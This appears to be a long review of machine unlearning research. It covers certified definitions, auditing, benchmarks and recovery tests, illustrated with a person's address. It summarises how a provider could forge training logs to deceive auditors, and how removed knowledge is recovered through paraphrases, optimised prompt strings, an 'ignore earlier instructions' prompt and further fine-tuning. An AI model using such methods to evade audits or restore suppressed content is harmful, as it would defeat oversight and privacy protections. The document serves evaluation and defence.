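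The definition also leaves the reference procedure open. Marino and colleagues compare the operator with ordinary retraining, whereas Sarmasarkar and colleagues require only that there be some reference procedure that uses the retain set alone. Under the looser requirement, a company could achieve ε = 0 by replacing its model's weights with random numbers after every request. A certificate therefore means little unless the provider names the reference procedure and reports how well the resulting model works.

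Certified unlearning comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the distribution of trained models. If a company trains with ε = 0.1 per example (and δ = 0), deleting three examples changes the distribution by at most ε = 0.3, so the company could honour Hanna Brook's request without changing the model. For a hundred examples the bound would be ε = 10, which is too weak to be useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues stress that certified unlearning has to hold for any subset of the data that someone might ask to remove.

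### Where the proofs exist

In many certified methods, a proof bounds the distance between the operator's weights and the reference's weights, and the operator then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining gap. Suppose retraining would set a model's only weight to 0.40, and the operator's value is provably within 0.01 of that. Laplace noise hides the gap to level ε if its average magnitude is 0.01/ε. At ε = 1 the noise averages 0.01 and does little harm, but at ε = 0.1 it averages 0.1, a quarter of the weight itself. A language model has billions of weights, and the operator has to add noise to all of them.

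Bounding the distance is easiest for strongly convex losses, whose error surface is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing an example then shifts that point only a little. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified algorithms need a convex loss of this sort, or at least a unique minimum. Regularised linear and logistic regression qualify, but neural networks don't, because their error surfaces have many valleys and removing a few examples can send training into a different one. Exact methods exist for k-means clustering, a simple way of grouping data, and for models that the provider split into shards before training.

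Only a handful of methods have proofs for non-convex losses. Koloskova and colleagues published one in 2025, a form of noisy fine-tuning with model clipping. The operator caps the size of the weights, which keeps any two models within a known distance of each other whatever the shape of the loss surface. The operator also trains on the retain set while adding noise, and this further training has to repair the damage the noise does.

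Rewind-to-delete, which Mu and Klabjan published in the same year, goes back to weights saved earlier in training and continues from there without the forget set. Early in training, the weights are still close to those that training without the forget set would have produced. Rewinding further reduces the difference that the noise must mask, but it also brings the amount of computation closer to that of full retraining. The proof covers only full-batch training, in which each step uses every example. For a large language model, that would mean processing the entire training text to make one small change to the weights. In practice, providers compute each step from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms for Machine Unlearning*, a conference abstract, describes the same limitation in earlier work and introduces algorithms meant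 to overcome it.

A provider with a finished language model has few ways to use these results. Bogen and colleagues point out that sharding must be in place before training starts, so it can't be added later to a model such as Llama 3 405B. They also note that a proof no longer holds when the implementation departs from its assumptions, even if the method still works reasonably well. Gradient ascent, the simplest operator in common use, has no certificate. The provider also can't simply measure ε, because that would mean comparing two distributions of huge models, which Marino and colleagues call computationally infeasible. They note that researchers use proxies such as membership inference instead.

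### Different data, the same weights

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor can never prove from a model's weights that a company retrained it without the deleted data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. Take a model with one weight and a batch of two documents, a choir newsletter with gradient 5 and a concert review with gradient 1. The average is 3. Two other documents with gradients 2 and 4 also average 3 and produce the same step. Nobody can work out from the weights alone which pair the program used.

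A detailed training record doesn't solve this. In a scheme called proof of learning, the provider logs each training batch and the weights before and after each step. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result lies within a small tolerance of the recorded weights. The scheme was designed to guard against thieves who steal a finished model and then have to invent its training history. In an unlearning dispute, the suspect is the provider, who already has the genuine log. The provider can find the steps that used Hanna Brook's newsletter, replace each batch with another that has nearly the same average gradient, and leave all the recorded weights alone. The new log doesn't contain the newsletter, but the model is unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

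Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make forging easier. Suppose that the updates from single examples typically differ from the overall average by σ = 0.001. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average update from a batch of b examples differs from the overall average by more than t is at most σ²/(b·t²). For t = 0.0001, that is 10% when b = 1,000 and 0.1% when b = 100,000. Two batches that both land within t of the average are within 2t of each other, so most large batches can replace most others. They also prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset can be extended into a larger one that can be forged from an entirely different dataset, provided the forger controls the batch size and can keep collecting data. No real forger has such freedom, so the theorem is best read as ruling out a universal guarantee.

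To test this in practice, they trained LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and tried to forge its training updates without a chosen image. Their program drew random batches that excluded the image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

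Thudi and colleagues conclude that outsiders can audit only whether a provider ran a particular algorithm, one designed to leave them evidence. Their further claim that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods seems too broad. Forging does defeat any definition that counts a model as having unlearned if training without the forget set could have produced its weights. But the forger chooses substitute batches by looking at the updates that the newsletter produced, so the forged run still depends on the newsletter. A certificate compares the operator with a fixed procedure that has no access to the forget set, and forging does not refute such a proof. However, ε is a property of the procedure, and an auditor with one set of weights cannot tell which procedure produced them. Thudi and colleagues accept this when they say that certified methods need a separate check that the certified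 algorithm ran.

Some forgeries don't require a search for substitute data. In Hanna Brook's case, one of the three pages is a web copy of the membership list. If the copy is exact and she asks the company to remove only the list, the company can replace the list with the copy in the log, and every gradient will match. Thudi and colleagues ask whether a provider in this position would be justified in doing nothing. For her address, it clearly would not, because the forget set should have included the copy.

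### Can a provider forge a record in practice?

The later dispute is mostly about how much error a verifier should accept. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning. It distinguishes exact forgery, where the two gradients are identical, from approximate forgery, where they differ slightly.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) defend exactness in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which gives conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced a given training step. A computer can check these conditions quickly on real training runs. The conditions held at every step the researchers sampled, including steps that count as forgeable by the earlier method. The researchers attribute the contradiction to loose definitions, and they show that small errors grow during training until the final models visibly differ. Baluta has presented the test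 as a way for courts to settle whether a company trained on an artist's work.

Errors do not accumulate if the forger keeps the original weights at every step, and the verifier recomputes one step at a time. Growing errors are therefore a weaker objection than the demand for zero error. A verifier with the same hardware, software and random seeds can insist on an exact match, which approximate forgeries fail.

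Because verifiers often lack the original hardware, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how far honest recomputations differ. Graphics cards add numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. Across four small models, the largest honest error at standard precision was about 10⁻⁶. Forged batches in which every example had changed produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones, so an informed verifier would easily catch them. With bfloat16, a less precise number format common in training large models, the forged errors were still about 100 times larger than the honest ones.

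Removing one person's page usually means changing one example in a large batch, and the results for this case are much less reassuring because the other examples help hide the substitution. In bfloat16, with one example in a hundred replaced, the forgeries had errors of the same size as honest noise or about ten times larger. In more precise formats, the errors were from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest noise. Forgery was easier when the model had already learned the example well, because the example's gradient was then small and many others could replace it. Early in training, gradients are large and substitutes are hard to find, but the forger has to succeed at every step that used the example, including the early ones.

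Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Suliman and colleagues found that honest recomputations of LeNet differed by about 10⁻⁸ on one type of card and by up to 10⁻⁶ between two types. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest provider with different hardware, but 10⁻⁶ is also the lowest error that Thudi and colleagues reported for their forgeries. The two groups measured under different conditions, so the match does not show that those forgeries would pass. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports that forged records reliably pass verification at practical tolerances such as 10⁻³, although Suliman and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is a very generous tolerance for small models.

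Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study how rare successful substitutes are. They prove that the volume of data points whose gradient lies within a tolerance τ of the target's shrinks like τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 10 and τ is 0.01, this factor is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. They infer that a forger would need unusual data points, which a statistical check of the logged batches could expose.

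That inference is weak when forgers search for substitutes. Thudi and colleagues built their forgeries from ordinary training images and relied on averaging over large batches rather than on finding a single perfect substitute. Volume is also the wrong measure for text, because the possible documents of a given length are separate points with no volume. Suliman and colleagues come closer to the practical difficulty by writing exact forgery for simple networks as a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid examples, such as images with impossible pixel values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible.

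So forging a whole batch looks detectable, but forging one document out of a large batch remains possible. None of these experiments used a large language model, and the biggest network had fewer than six million weights. Large models combine big batches with low-precision arithmetic, the conditions that helped the forgers most. An auditor with only the weights and a log has evidence that the provider's account is plausible, but needs further proof to establish what the provider computed. Thudi and colleagues warn that even this proof is not enough by itself, because a provider could compute honestly with a dishonestly chosen batch. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

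### Why removal doesn't control the output

Even if the company proves that it retrained without the three pages, the chatbot may still give the address, because A(R) can infer it from the retain set. The definition of certified unlearning implies that if the reference procedure's models give the target in a fraction q of answers on average, the unlearned models do so in at most a fraction e^ε·q + δ.

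Suppose the retrained reference can work out Hanna Brook's address and gives it 8% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model gives it at most 8.8% of the time and, by the same inequality with the two models swapped, at least 7.2%. Under a tight certificate, the model must therefore disclose the address about as often as the reference does, and an operator that hid it much better would break the certificate.

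Bogen and colleagues argue that removing training data and suppressing outputs are different goals. Suppose a provider has removed a patient's records and retrained the model, but the retain set includes many similar patients. A user enters the patient's address and some demographic details, and the model infers a sensitive fact about her health, even though nothing in the weights came from her records. No choice of forget set entirely avoids this problem, because the information the model generalises from is spread across data about other people. Fictional characters, such as Mickey Mouse in the earlier example, raise the same difficulty. A provider that tried to remove Spiderman by deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books, red and blue would remove far more from the model than the character.

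The patient's case also shows how a prompt can restore what unlearning removed, which Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning". Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Someone who explains a removed idea, or supplies the pieces from which it follows, can make the model behave as though the idea had never been removed. A model that has lost one recipe but kept general chemistry may reconstruct the recipe from a description of the ingredients and their reactions. A retrieval store can supply this information without the user's help, because it adds passages to the prompt automatically.

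A certificate compares the unlearned model with the reference on the same prompt, so it remains valid even when the prompt contains enough help for both to give the answer. To prevent this by changing the weights, the provider would have to weaken the model's general ability to reason about chemistry. Controls on prompts and outputs are the more obvious remedy, although they have to recognise the same content in many forms.

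Removal isn't always necessary either. A publisher that only worries about the chatbot repeating its novels may be satisfied if a filter blocks the passages, even if the model's weights still hold them. Bogen and colleagues say that whether removal is necessary depends on the law in question. If a statute requires a company to remove a piece of training data, suppressing the output probably won't comply. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman, like one that blocks an address, has to hold some knowledge of its target, so the provider may remove that knowledge from the model and still need it elsewhere in the system.

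### Bounding the target risk instead

If the aim is to control output, a guarantee can refer to output directly. Feng and colleagues propose a limit on the averages with which they measure suppression. Write Π for the provider's declared distribution of queries, h(x, y) for the presence test's score, from 0 to 1, for answer y to query x, and Q for the system's output distribution. The target risk is

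risk(Q) = E_{x∼Π} E_{y∼Q(·|x)} [h(x, y)]

which is simply the average score. The robust target risk is the highest such average over a declared list of transformations of Π, such as paraphrase, translation or reversing the question. The guarantee is that this stays below a stated limit.

Suppose the chatbot reveals Hanna Brook's address in 0.1% of answers to direct questions, 0.4% of answers to reversed questions and 6% of answers to questions in Welsh. If direct questions are the base distribution, the target risk is 0.1% and the robust target risk is 6%. A provider that left Welsh off its list of transformations could truthfully report a robust risk of 0.4%. Adding a transformation cannot lower the robust risk, so readers need the list to interpret a low figure.

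Even a complete list doesn't protect against a determined questioner, because the robust risk takes the worst group of queries but averages within each group. One wording could produce the address every time and still add only 0.1 percentage points to the average if it made up a thousandth of its group. An ordinary user will probably never hit on that wording, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, everyone can use it.

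Because h depends on the query as well as the answer, it can handle ununlearning better than a plain search for the address. The provider can decide that an answer counts as a leak only if it contains something the user had not already typed, but it still has to decide how much help to allow. If the declared queries include ones that supply nearly all the pieces, the system may have to refuse ordinary requests to meet the limit. If those queries are left out, the guarantee does not cover them. The test h may also be wrong. For example, a test that looks for "14 Mill Lane" scores "the corner house on Mill Lane" as zero.

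Nobody yet knows how to prove a low robust risk for a large generative model, and Feng and colleagues list formal guarantees beyond retraining equivalence among the open problems. A provider can instead estimate the risk from samples. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 randomly drawn queries with no disclosures, and another 3,000 for each transformation. To show that the risk is below one in a million, it needs about three million. These calculations are valid only for the distribution the provider sampled from.

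A bound on output also does not constrain the weights, since a filter can bring the target risk to zero without changing the model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) criticises current verification for assuming that an output which resembles unlearning implies a matching change in the model. Feng and colleagues' bound does not depend on that assumption, because a filter and a weight edit are equally good ways to reach the limit, but anyone who reads the bound as evidence of removal is making it. For Hanna Brook, a low target risk over a well-chosen list of queries would do much to keep strangers from her door, but the company could achieve it while still using all three of her pages.

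## Experiments that question the unlearned model

The easiest way to find out what a system still discloses is to ask it questions and score the answers. The tester needs only black-box access, a set of queries and a scorer that applies the presence test to each answer. For Hanna Brook, the tester could ask a few hundred questions about where she lives and search the answers for her street. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with fixed scoring rules, so that they can compare operators.

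### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

Three benchmarks from 2024 dominate the work on text. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, brought them together in one software package.

Maini and colleagues built TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) around 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher trains a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove some of the authors, for example two or twenty. No other text mentions these people, so the forget set is complete. The model learns the facts in a short final round of training, so producing the retrained reference takes little compute.

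For each question, TOFU calculates the ratio between the probability of a reworded correct answer and that of a similar wrong one. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as forgetting. A model therefore passes when the test finds no difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to find one. With two authors (40 questions), a model can pass even if the two cumulative distributions are about 27 percentage points apart, compared with about 9 points for twenty authors (400 questions).

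MUSE uses real news articles and copyrighted books. It checks whether the model repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, and whether membership inference still detects that the texts were in its training data. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers put these to existing models without training them on anything first. A model counts as having forgotten if its accuracy falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while its general ability stays high. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%.

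For image generators, the scorer is usually another program, such as a style recogniser, an object detector or a face matcher. The target counts as suppressed when that program no longer finds it in pictures made from prompts that ask for it. Other tests include pictures in the question. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions about images, some from the MMBench collection, and compares their accuracy on the forget questions with a retrained reference model's.

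### Asking in another way

A benchmark's standard questions are direct queries. The survey by Feng and colleagues makes coverage a condition for valid evidence, meaning the queries have to span the different routes to the target. Adding more direct questions does not improve coverage if people can also reach the target through rewording, inference, another language or a picture.

Rewording alone can change the result. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found that small changes to benchmark questions, with no attempt to attack the model, contradicted reported successes. They blame the benchmarks partly for encouraging developers to fit their operators to the test questions. In the same year, Doshi and Stickland found that simple paraphrasing could raise an unlearned model's score tenfold, according to Dorna and colleagues. (A tenfold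 rise could be from 1% to 10% or from 0.1% to 1%, so the ratio alone doesn't establish how much comes back.)

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures forgetting by the worst case over its paraphrases, because an average can hide one wording that always retrieves the unlearned information. It also tries each paraphrase after showing the model some related questions and answers that it is allowed to keep. For retained knowledge it uses the average, because a paraphrased question can have an equally valid but differently worded answer.

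In tests for *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), indirect questions, which require the model to combine several facts, were often more successful at recovering removed facts than direct questions. This held for most of the models and for five unlearning operators, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The likely reason is that the operators leave the surrounding facts intact. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because a reference model retrained without the removed facts might also infer some of the answers from the surrounding ones.

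The clearest figures come from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), which translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers taught a seven-billion-weight Qwen model about TOFU's authors in one language, then trained it in one language to say that it didn't know the answers to questions about two of them. They then asked about those two in all five languages, and another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over five forget sets, for questions in the language in which the model learned the facts.

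| Language in which the model learned the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, which share an alphabet with English, but little or none of what it had learned in Russian or Chinese. A provider that unlearned and tested only in English would have missed this and reported almost complete success. For facts learned in Russian, unlearning in English lowered the score on English questions from an already low 12 to 2, but the model still scored 85 in Russian.

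The same experiment suggests that translating a question does not always recover unlearned facts. Even before unlearning, facts learned in English scored no more than 15 when tested in the other languages, so there was little for a translated question to recover. A commercial model could behave differently, because it may have been trained on text about the same person in several languages.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested seven versions of TOFU, including Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and Latin letters. Only UNLEARN, an operator they had developed, met TOFU's criterion when they unlearned in one language and tested in another. Unlearning in several languages at once improved the result for every language they had left out. Their later position paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*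 (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), highlights a Llama 3 model that, after unlearning in English, met the criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed it in Hindi script.

Lizzo and Heck take this failure as evidence that the facts remain accessible. TOFU's criterion can't establish that by itself, because a model can fail it by differing from the reference in either direction. In their own English results, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's usefulness score to zero and its p-value to about 10⁻²², from about 10⁻¹⁵ before unlearning. The p-value fell because the ruined model was very unlike the reference, regardless of which facts remained accessible. Xiang and colleagues scored the answers directly, so their figures are better evidence that facts survive in another language.

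Systems that handle both pictures and text can also be tested with cross-modal queries. A chatbot that no longer connects a name with an address in writing might still do so when a user uploads a photograph of the house. Feng and colleagues recommend testing captions, questions about images and reconstruction of images from text, because a model can pass tests in one medium and still leak information in another.

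In its main experiments, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found no sign of hidden knowledge when it tested unlearned models on variants of the forget questions. The models answered correctly about as often as the retrained reference did. But some of them may have had little of this knowledge even before unlearning. At that stage, the image-and-text model LLaVA beat the reference on the MMBench forget questions by 18 percentage points. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, its lead fell to 5 points, apparently because much of what it had learned was the position of the right answer in the list.

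When the researchers trained LLaVA on shuffled options instead, its lead was almost the same in either order. After this training, the unlearned versions got 25% of the forget questions on one question set wrong in the usual order but right when reordered, compared with 6% for the reference. On the other set, the figures were 9% and 7%. The reassuring main result may therefore partly reflect models that had memorised answer positions. A tester should check that the original model knows the target before crediting an operator with removing it.

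### Scoring what comes back

Wider coverage doesn't help unless the scorer measures the right thing, a condition Feng and colleagues call alignment. A search for the full address misses descriptions of the house, while a search for "Mill Lane" also flags harmless answers about the street. Scores based on shared words have a similar weakness, because repeating the part of a sentence that contains no secret can raise the score. Using a second language model as judge avoids some of these errors, but the judge may have its own biases.

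An unlearned model's measured accuracy can depend on the answer format. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the survey's, put an optimised string of text before each WMDP biology question to an unlearned model. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the option letter that the model considered most probable, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. The string nearly restored the original model's accuracy in the first format but hardly helped in the second, so testers who each used only one format could have reached opposite conclusions.

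In another experiment, they searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly. If a short addition is enough, the model probably holds most of the information already. By this measure, NPO slightly reduced the information a model appeared to hold when it had to choose among the four letters, but increased it when the model had to write the answer. Unlearning is unlikely to have added information, so the measure must also reflect something else, such as a change in how readily the model writes an answer.

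Feng, Xu and colleagues also argue that a prompt can itself supply the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,430 bits. An attack string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers.

To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that copy. When they put the string before the questions given to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that prompts can inject knowledge, which seems too strong. Seven questions are unlikely to supply the answers to more than a thousand others, and the string may have helped the model to use knowledge it already had or to cope with the format.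 Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat every success of an optimised prompt as proof that unlearning failed.

TOFU is also partly guessable. The same group took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never read about. The biographies must share patterns from which a model can guess, so a correct answer about a removed author need not come from memory.

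They ask testers to limit and disclose how much information their prompts could carry, and to report results in several answer formats. They also recommend memorisation tests as a one-sided check. If a model can still reproduce a training example from a very short prompt, unlearning has failed, but a model's failure to reproduce it doesn't show that unlearning worked.

Three of TOFU's five creators co-wrote this critique. The closest thing to a reply is *OpenUnlearning*, which the other two wrote with one of the three and several colleagues. Dorna and colleagues accept that TOFU's reuse of training questions can distort scores, and they test with paraphrased questions instead. Their main response to the doubts about scoring is to test the scores themselves. They trained 30 models on the target facts, in various formats, and 30 without them, then measured how well each of 12 scores told the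 two groups apart. They report this as the probability that a score ranks a model with the knowledge above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Plain word overlap scored 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five wrongly. Using paraphrased answers raised this to 0.89. TOFU's comparison of right and wrong answers scored highest, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest, scored 0.92. These last two measures need more than ordinary chat access, because the tester has to read token probabilities or start the model's answer.

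All 60 models were versions of one small Llama model, and the only target was a set of invented authors, so a score that works in this test might do worse when the target is a real person or a field of science. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the criticism that existing benchmarks are weak measures of progress. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the same kind of check to scores for models that process images as well as text.

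Their comparison of operators also shows why less disclosure is not always better evidence of removal. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean less sign of the forget set, the reference model retrained without that data scored 0.31. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.97, so the unlearned model showed far less sign of the data than a model that had never seen it. This may be acceptable if a provider only wants to keep an address out of answers, but such a score is evidence against the claim that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the address.

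### Measuring the neighbouring content

An operator that suppresses everything near the target will score very well on target queries. Feng and colleagues therefore require separate measurements of general ability and boundary content, a condition they call resolution.

TOFU summarises general ability with the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for the retained invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. This mean falls sharply if any score is close to zero, so it exposes a complete collapse in one area but not the loss of a few facts within an area. TOFU also removes whole authors, so it doesn't test whether a model can lose one fact about a person and keep the rest, as Hanna Brook's request requires.

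*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) measures this more directly. It represents facts as links in a network and, for each target fact, samples 30 others within three links of either end of the target. It reports the model's accuracy on these facts separately from the model's results on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The sample excludes any fact that helps to reconstruct the target, because the unlearning method deliberately breaks such chains of inference.

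That exclusion is reasonable, but it makes unlearning look less damaging. For example, the street directory described earlier helps a model work out Hanna Brook's address by listing her neighbours. An operator could remove their entries to prevent this, and under this rule the loss would not count as damage. A provider should list the supporting facts it chose to remove alongside its score for the neighbouring facts it tried to keep.

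### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a tester with good queries and a good scorer finds no disclosure at all. If the system discloses the target at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%, the limit given earlier. A system with that disclosure rate would disclose the target about 1,000 times in a million similar queries, yet about one in twenty samples of 3,000 queries would contain no disclosures. The table applies the formula to other sample sizes, including TOFU's 40 and 400 questions.

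| Independent queries with no disclosure | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence | Disclosures per million similar queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But they hold only if the queries are drawn independently from the kind of traffic the claim covers. If the tester writes 100 questions and has a program produce 30 paraphrases of each, the 3,000 queries may carry only about as much information as 100 independent ones, for which the limit is about 3%. Repeating one prompt 3,000 times on a system that always picks the most probable token adds nothing after the first answer. If the scorer misses one disclosure in five, the limit for 3,000 independent queries rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

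Enlarging the sample doesn't help if it still omits a kind of query that users send. Suppose all 3,000 test queries were in English, 2% of users write in Welsh, and Welsh questions reveal the address 6% of the time, as in the earlier example. A million real queries would then include 20,000 in Welsh and produce about 1,200 disclosures, which is more than the upper limit suggested by the English test for the whole system, even if English queries never reveal the address.

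A clean result therefore supports a claim of suppression over the queries tested, subject to the sampling limit and the scorer's errors. It is not evidence of removal, because several mechanisms would produce the same answers. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient ascent as intended to remove knowledge and RMU as intended only to suppress it. Yet both can pass the same output test, as can a filter over an unchanged model. In Hanna Brook's case, the company could truthfully report that its chatbot withheld her address in 3,000 independent English queries, direct and reworded. It should add that it did not test Welsh, photographs or determined attackers.

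## Experiments that test whether removed content can be recovered

A chatbot that did not give Hanna Brook's address in any of 3,000 answers may still have it in its weights. One way to test this is to train the model a little further on unrelated text and ask again. Suppose the text is newsletters from choirs in other towns, none of which mention her, and the model then answers "14 Mill Lane" 30% of the time. The newsletters can't have taught it the address. If Mill Lane has 40 houses, a model that had only the street would produce the right number by chance 2.5% of the time. The address was therefore probably in the weights throughout, and unlearning had only stopped the model from producing it.

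The least invasive recovery test changes only the prompt and leaves the weights alone. *DUET* (2026) first suppressed a model's knowledge of Harry Potter by placing a block of text before each question, which cut its score on those questions from 40 to 4.5. A prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. When *DUET* instead trained the same behaviour into the weights, the score was 6.0, and the prompt raised it only to 7.3. Changing the weights gave better protection against this prompt, but the result doesn't establish what the weights still held.

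### Why the control model matters

If a tester trains a model on the removed content, the content will appear even if the model never had it before. The test is therefore informative only if the tester compares how quickly the content appears in the unlearned model and in a control model that never had it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. To remove the first model's Korean, they trained it to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two hardly differed. A test of its outputs would have shown near-perfect unlearning. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the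 English-only model. All three had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference in speed must have come from what was left in the weights. The result was the same in an arithmetic experiment, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

Other tests train the model further on text that lacks the answers, as in the choir example. *BLUR* (2025) varies how relevant this text is to the target. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds that, ideally, a retrained reference model should not recover the target from such text. The reference must get the same extra training, because even harmless text may help a model infer an answer.

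A control also guards against tests that are too strong. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that optimise the numbers a model receives as input, instead of choosing words. Chen and colleagues found that these attacks can produce information the model never saw, so they could appear to recover content even from a model that was never trained on it.

Further training can raise a model's target score by repairing general damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had damaged a seven-billion-weight model called Zephyr so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, about what guessing would give. Further training raised its target score by 0.165 and its general accuracy to 55%. The researchers conclude that the training had partly repaired the model rather than restored specific knowledge. Three similarly damaged versions of a Llama model stayed broken and regained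 at most 0.012. Testers therefore need to report general ability before and after the test as well as the target score.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, far above chance. A model could pick up that habit during further training and appear to have recovered hazardous knowledge. The study therefore excluded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

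### Further training of language models

Two results from 2024 made recovery tests prominent. Ren and colleagues recount that one group restored apparently unlearned information with a small amount of related but harmless text, and another did so by training the model on facts independent of the ones it tested.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through methods related to RMU, the operator that misdirects activations. A small amount of training on the material to be forgotten, or on closely related material, fully restored the knowledge, but training on unrelated material did not. Training on material from one field also restored knowledge of the other. Text about one field is unlikely to have taught the models answers in the other, so the operator had probably blocked both through a shared mechanism that the training undid. How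 closely the text must relate to the removed knowledge seems to vary, since *BLUR* reports that general-purpose text restored some biosecurity knowledge.

An excellent score before a recovery test does not predict a good one afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning operator that almost eliminated disclosure on one part of TOFU, with a leakage score of 0.01 from a judge model. The next best operator scored 0.62, and the six others scored at least 1.2. Both leading operators scored worse after the researchers trained the models on the forget set. This result is hard to interpret without a control, because the forget set contains the answers, and a model that had never seen them would also have learned some from this training.

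*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found a similar pattern on three models: accuracy recovered most after further training for the operators that had looked best before it. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy can recover by 34 points if an operator cuts it from 64% to 30%, but by only four if an operator cuts it to 60%. The pattern is still a good reason not to choose an operator by its benchmark score.

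The best figures for resistance to recovery come from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduces an operator called JensUn. After unlearning facts on five topics, the researchers retrained the model on two of them and asked about the other three. After the longest run, it answered 9 of 60 questions correctly. When they retrained on ten of the 20 questions in a single topic, the model answered one of the other ten correctly. These samples are small, and one correct answer in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 39%. Interpreting the 9 of 60 also requires knowing how many a model without the facts would get right. An older combination of NPO with a technique meant to resist relearning did much worse, and its worst-case accuracy on the forget questions rose to 58%.

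### Further training of image generators

Research on diffusion models developed in parallel. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) named the problem "concept resurgence", and *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposed a defence that simulates later training during unlearning, so that an attempt to relearn the target also destroys related harmless concepts.

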